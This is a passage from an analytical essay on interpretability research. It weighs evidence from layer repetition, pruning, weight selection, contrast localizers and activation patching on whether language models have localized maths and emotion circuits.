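Other researchers had already found a similar pattern on much more material. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracks hidden states on reasoning problems in languages with large and small amounts of training data. The hidden states converge on an English-centred path through the layers, especially for languages with more data. This supports a shared middle format, although "universal" somewhat overstates it because the format favours English.

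The same researchers also used the logit lens, which turns an intermediate hidden state into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. On easier problems, the correct answer often became likely well before the last layer. On harder benchmarks, this pattern largely disappeared in every language and at every model size. Ng's maths questions are hard for a model that can't write out its working, so their answers may not be readable in the middle layers either.

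Researchers at Anthropic describe another kind of middle zone in the company's model Claude. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that a band of intermediate layers contains a "J-space" whose contents the model can report. They compare it to the global workspace that one theory of consciousness places in the human brain. This is again evidence for a zone, but it doesn't identify a short block inside it.

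Ng writes that the middle zone matches the helpful ranges on the map of Qwen3.5-27B almost perfectly. That zone, layers 10 to 49, contains all four ranges Ng released, but it contains 820 of the 2,080 possible ranges in total. The similarity curve stays high across all 40 layers, so it can't be used to choose layer 33 over layer 15.

### Predicting a block from stable updates

CircuitProbe, the program by Panuganti, tries to find specific blocks from hidden states alone. It runs the model once on 10 to 50 short texts and records how far each layer moves the hidden state. In the first few layers, this distance can differ by a factor of 10 to 50 between neighbours. After that it settles down, and CircuitProbe looks for the block where this happens:

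$$S = 1.5\,z_{\text{gradient}} + z_{\text{growth}} + t_{\text{transition}} + 0.5\,z_{\text{rank}}$$

The first term is high when update size barely varies within the block. The second rewards a typical rate of growth in the variance between texts, and the third adds a bonus if the layers just before the block made much larger changes. The last rewards updates that point in many different directions. A separate score picks out blocks with unusually large and varied updates, and the final ranking uses the higher of the two scores.

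The calculation takes about five minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 7 to 25 hours on a graphics card for a sweep. Panuganti ran it on nine models and reports that the top prediction was within two layers of the best block in every case with a known answer. Detailed sweeps were available for three of the nine:

| Model | Blocks in the sweep | Best early block | Prediction in Panuganti's table | Prediction in Panuganti's text |
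|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 42 | Layers 6–10 | Layers 5–9 | Best block ranked 6th of 114 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–10 | Layers 3–5 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | Layers 2–4 | Layers 3–5 | Layers 2–4 |

The two predictions for Qwen2.5-7B have no layers in common, so whether the method succeeded there depends on which one is correct. Phi-4 is not a fair test, because Panuganti settled on the scoring method after studying the hidden states around blocks that were already known. An earlier version, which looked only for unusual updates, had ranked Phi-4's best block 93rd. In another model, TinyLlama, the best block ranked fourth.

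CircuitProbe also predicts a second "reasoning circuit" at the end of every model, and in eight of the nine models it is the last three layers. Repeating late layers usually harms arithmetic. In Phi-4, repeating the late block that Panuganti cites let the model answer one more reasoning question correctly but lowered its maths score by about 4 per cent.

The start of the early block stayed the same when Panuganti changed the number of texts, replaced reasoning problems with general text, or translated the texts into Hindi, Chinese and French. Panuganti concludes that training fixes the position of reasoning circuits early on. But a signal that is the same for reasoning problems and ordinary text is poor evidence of reasoning. It fits better with a general change of format at the early edge of the middle zone, 10 to 25 per cent of the way through the model.

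CircuitProbe can't confirm the sweeps independently either, because its known answers come from repeating layers and running small probes. On Qwen3-8B, where others had measured the gains from repeating layers, its prediction missed the blocks they found.

### Removing layers

Early studies of layer removal described broad zones. Lad and colleagues supported their four stages partly with measurements that don't depend on any test score. Compared with later layers, early layers direct more of their attention to the previous five tokens, and attention contributes more to their updates. Predictions read from the hidden state hardly improve until about halfway through the layers. The stages blur into one another, so they are a poor match for circuits with sharp boundaries.

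Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured the angle between the hidden states entering and leaving each block, deleted the block with the smallest angle and repaired the model with a little fine-tuning. Llama-2-70B kept most of its question-answering ability until 40 to 50 per cent of its layers were removed, after which its performance collapsed. The layers that mattered least were usually the deeper ones.

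Those question-answering tests require very little writing. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it on answers from the intact model. It recovered about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on tests that required a written solution or summary. Full retraining on GSM8K problems raised a pruned Llama's score on that test from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the intact model.

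Removing one layer at a time gives a more precise location. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* covers four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, including the base models and versions trained for reasoning. On GSM8K and MATH-500, removing layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, cut accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent. The same layers mattered in nearly all the versions. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no layer stood out, and the largest losses were 10 to 30 per cent. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23.

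Shrestha and colleagues then checked whether removing layers damaged only written reasoning. They gave Llama 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle lowered accuracy on this test too, so the model had lost some ability to do arithmetic. The test is closer to Ng's maths probe than GSM8K is, though the sums are far easier.

These results are better evidence for specialised layers than the maps are, because they show what the ordinary model relies on. But the layers may not specialise in maths. Removing layer 23 of Qwen also sharply increased unmatched parentheses in the model's code, while most removals left summaries of news articles largely intact. Arithmetic and code might both depend on the same operation, such as keeping track of structure.

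The sharp locations also depend on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing early layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, by at most about 0.06, with smaller losses continuing into the middle layers. Layers that are critical for writing a solution may matter much less for choosing one from a list.

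Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, allows a direct comparison with the repeats:

| Evidence | Layers |
|---|---|
| Best repeat in Panuganti's sweep | 3–5 |
| Repeat that most improved the ARC-AGI puzzles, in a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 15–18 |
| Largest change in how the hidden states group tokens, on maths text | About 20–25 |
| Removal that most harms written maths | 23 |

The third row comes from an exploratory analysis in *Layer Importance*, which clustered the tokens of one long maths prompt at each layer and compared the clusters with those at layer 0. The clustering results agree with the removal results, but neither set matches the results of repeating layers. When Panuganti repeated layers 23 to 25, the maths score fell by a third. The repeat that worked best was among the early layers, some of which Shrestha and colleagues could remove with little effect.

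Layer 23 therefore seems to do useful work for maths that the model needs only once. Panuganti tried only ten blocks and used different maths questions, so repeating a different block might work better. Even so, a researcher who used the best repeat to locate this model's maths circuit would have looked at the wrong end of the layer stack.

### Weights that matter for maths

A layer of an 8-billion-parameter model contains roughly 200 million weights, so removing the whole layer is a crude test. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for individual weights that matter for maths but not for other language tasks. Their method, MathNeuro, runs the model on *N* maths problems and scores the weight *W*ᵢⱼ, which connects input *j* to neuron *i*:

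$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j^{k}\|$$

Here ‖*X*ⱼᵏ‖ is the overall size of input *j* across the tokens of problem *k*. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is active. MathNeuro calculates a second set of scores on reading-comprehension or general-knowledge questions. It then takes the top few per cent of weights for maths in each layer and discards any that are also in the top few per cent for the other task.

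In Llama 3.2 1B, this left 1.5 to 1.8 per cent of the model's weights. Setting them to zero destroyed its performance on GSM8K, while scores for reading comprehension and general knowledge fell about as much as when Christ and colleagues zeroed the same number of random weights. The weights selected using two random samples of at least 100 problems overlapped by about 95 per cent. The selected weights also mattered for maths tests that were not used to select them.

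Christ and colleagues improved maths performance by multiplying the selected weights by 1.1 in the smaller models and by 1.01 in the largest. GSM8K scores rose by 4 to 17 per cent across five models. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because they are the best results from several selection sizes on 200 test problems. Still, they show that strengthening part of a model's existing computation can improve its maths without a second pass. Some of Ng's gains could have the same cause.

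The selected weights were spread almost evenly over the layers, and Christ and colleagues conclude that maths ability is distributed through the whole model. Their method partly guarantees this result, because every layer contributes the same percentage of its weights as candidates and only the later filtering can make the layers differ. Ranking the weights from all layers together would test the conclusion better, though it would have to allow for activations that grow with depth. MathNeuro is good evidence that some weights specialise in maths, but it can't show whether those weights are concentrated in a block of layers.

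### Borrowing a method from brain scans

Neuroscientists look for the brain regions involved in an ability by comparing activity during two closely matched tasks. To study theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, they have participants read stories about someone with a false belief and stories about an outdated photograph. Both involve information that is no longer true, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. Regions that respond more strongly to those stories are candidates for theory of mind.

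In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this to 11 language models and five models that also process images. They used ten stories of each kind, and for maths they compared hard sums with easy ones. In each model, they found the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to each contrast. A unit is one number in the hidden state at one layer. They set those units to zero and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing random units or the least responsive ones.

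The responsive units were no more important than the controls. On a maths benchmark, zeroing the least responsive units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing the maths units did more harm than zeroing the theory-of-mind units. The method therefore failed to separate maths from theory of mind, a pair of tasks close to Ng's own.

Ten stories may have been too few. For *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,400 new items modelled on materials from brain-scan studies. The items covered false beliefs, irony and deceit, economic games and moral intentions. In 20 models, zeroing the units selected with these items lowered theory-of-mind scores more than zeroing control units did. It also lowered scores on tests of implied meaning, but did not clearly lower scores on two general language benchmarks.

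The overall effect came mainly from three of the eight ways of selecting units. Zeroing the units selected by the other five did no more harm than the controls. Zeroing some of the same units also impaired entity tracking (keeping track of where objects are and what has happened to them). Understanding a false-belief story requires entity tracking too, so the units may not be specific to reasoning about minds.

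In the Qwen2.5 models, the units for false beliefs were mostly in the middle and late layers, and those for irony and deceit in the last layers. In Panuganti's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, repeating layers 3 to 5 worked best and also raised the emotion score. These layers don't match the units' positions, but the units are a poor guide to where a computation happens. Once a layer writes something into the residual stream, later layers carry it along, so a difference between two kinds of story can show up most clearly many layers after it was computed.

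### Transferring an emotion between stories

Activation patching, which Tsvilodub and colleagues recommend for more precise work, deals with this problem. A researcher runs the model on two inputs with different answers, such as a story about joy and a story about fear, and saves an activation from the joy run. The researcher then reruns the fear story, replacing the activation at the same location with the saved one. If the model now answers "joy", that location carries information that determines the answer. Patching the whole hidden state transfers everything the model has computed so far, while patching only the update from one layer's attention or feed-forward network tests what that layer adds.

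In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used patching on ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They started with 6,800 short descriptions of real events, each labelled by its writer with one of 13 emotions. For each model, they kept only the descriptions it labelled correctly, which left at least 2,700.

In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patching the hidden state had no effect in the early layers and transferred the emotion reliably from about layer 10 onwards. Patching the attention updates worked only around layers 9 to 11, and patching the feed-forward updates worked in slightly later layers. This suggests that attention in a few middle layers collects the emotional information from the story and the feed-forward networks then process it. The other nine models showed the same pattern in their middle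 layers.

Three other tests gave the same result. Classifiers trained on the hidden states stopped improving at about layer 10, and disabling the attention step in that layer alone clearly reduced accuracy. Tak and colleagues also found directions in the hidden state for how people judge a situation, such as whether someone else caused it. Strengthening that direction at layer 9 made the model answer "anger" more often. Similar changes in earlier layers gave implausible results, and changes in later layers had no effect. A control task with similar wording but a question about syntax depended on the final layers instead.

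This method supports a specific location more strongly than the others here. That support is limited because the main patching experiments replaced five neighbouring layers at once, almost a third of the smallest model. The strong effect of disabling a single layer's attention is also hard to reconcile with a block that works only as a whole.

None of the ten models appears on Ng's emotion maps, so only relative depth can be compared:

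| Model | Evidence | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Patching attention updates | 9–11 of 16 | 56–75% |
| Qwen2-72B | Good patch on the emotion map | About 45–54 of 80 | 56–69% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Best emotion gain on the small probe | 29–33 of 64 | 45–53% |
| Qwen3-4B | Emotion gains in the blogger's sweep | 7–16 of 36 | 19–47% |

The match is good with Qwen2-72B but poor with Qwen3-4B. All four are somewhere in the middle, where the best damped loops also tend to be, so the agreement is better evidence for a general zone than for Ng's particular blocks.

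### Patching one of Ng's blocks

Patching could test those blocks directly. For example, a researcher could test layers 30 to 34 of Qwen3.5-27B, the range Ng released as size L, using two scenes in which the model rates a character's annoyance at 2 and at 8. The researcher would save the updates these five layers make in the second scene, just before the model writes the rating, and use them to replace the same layers' updates in the first scene. If the first scene's rating rises towards 8, the block supplies information about annoyance in the unaltered model.

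Running the same test on every window of five layers would mean testing 60 positions. A peak at layers 30 to 34 would support Ng's location without repeating any layers. A broad plateau would suggest a general zone, and a peak near the end would suggest layers that produce the answer. Running the test with pairs of maths questions would show whether the same layers contribute to both tasks. Patching single layers within the block would show whether its effect depends on all five, which bears on the minimality criterion for circuits.

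In a model that repeats the block, researchers could also patch only the second pass, replacing its updates with those from a different question. If the gain remains, the second pass probably acts as a general disturbance or changes the formatting. If the answer moves towards the other question's answer, the second pass carries information about the problem itself.

Testing all 60 windows on 200 pairs of scenes, the number Tak and colleagues used in some of their tests, would take 12,000 patched answers, less than a fifth of the 66,592 in the original sweep.
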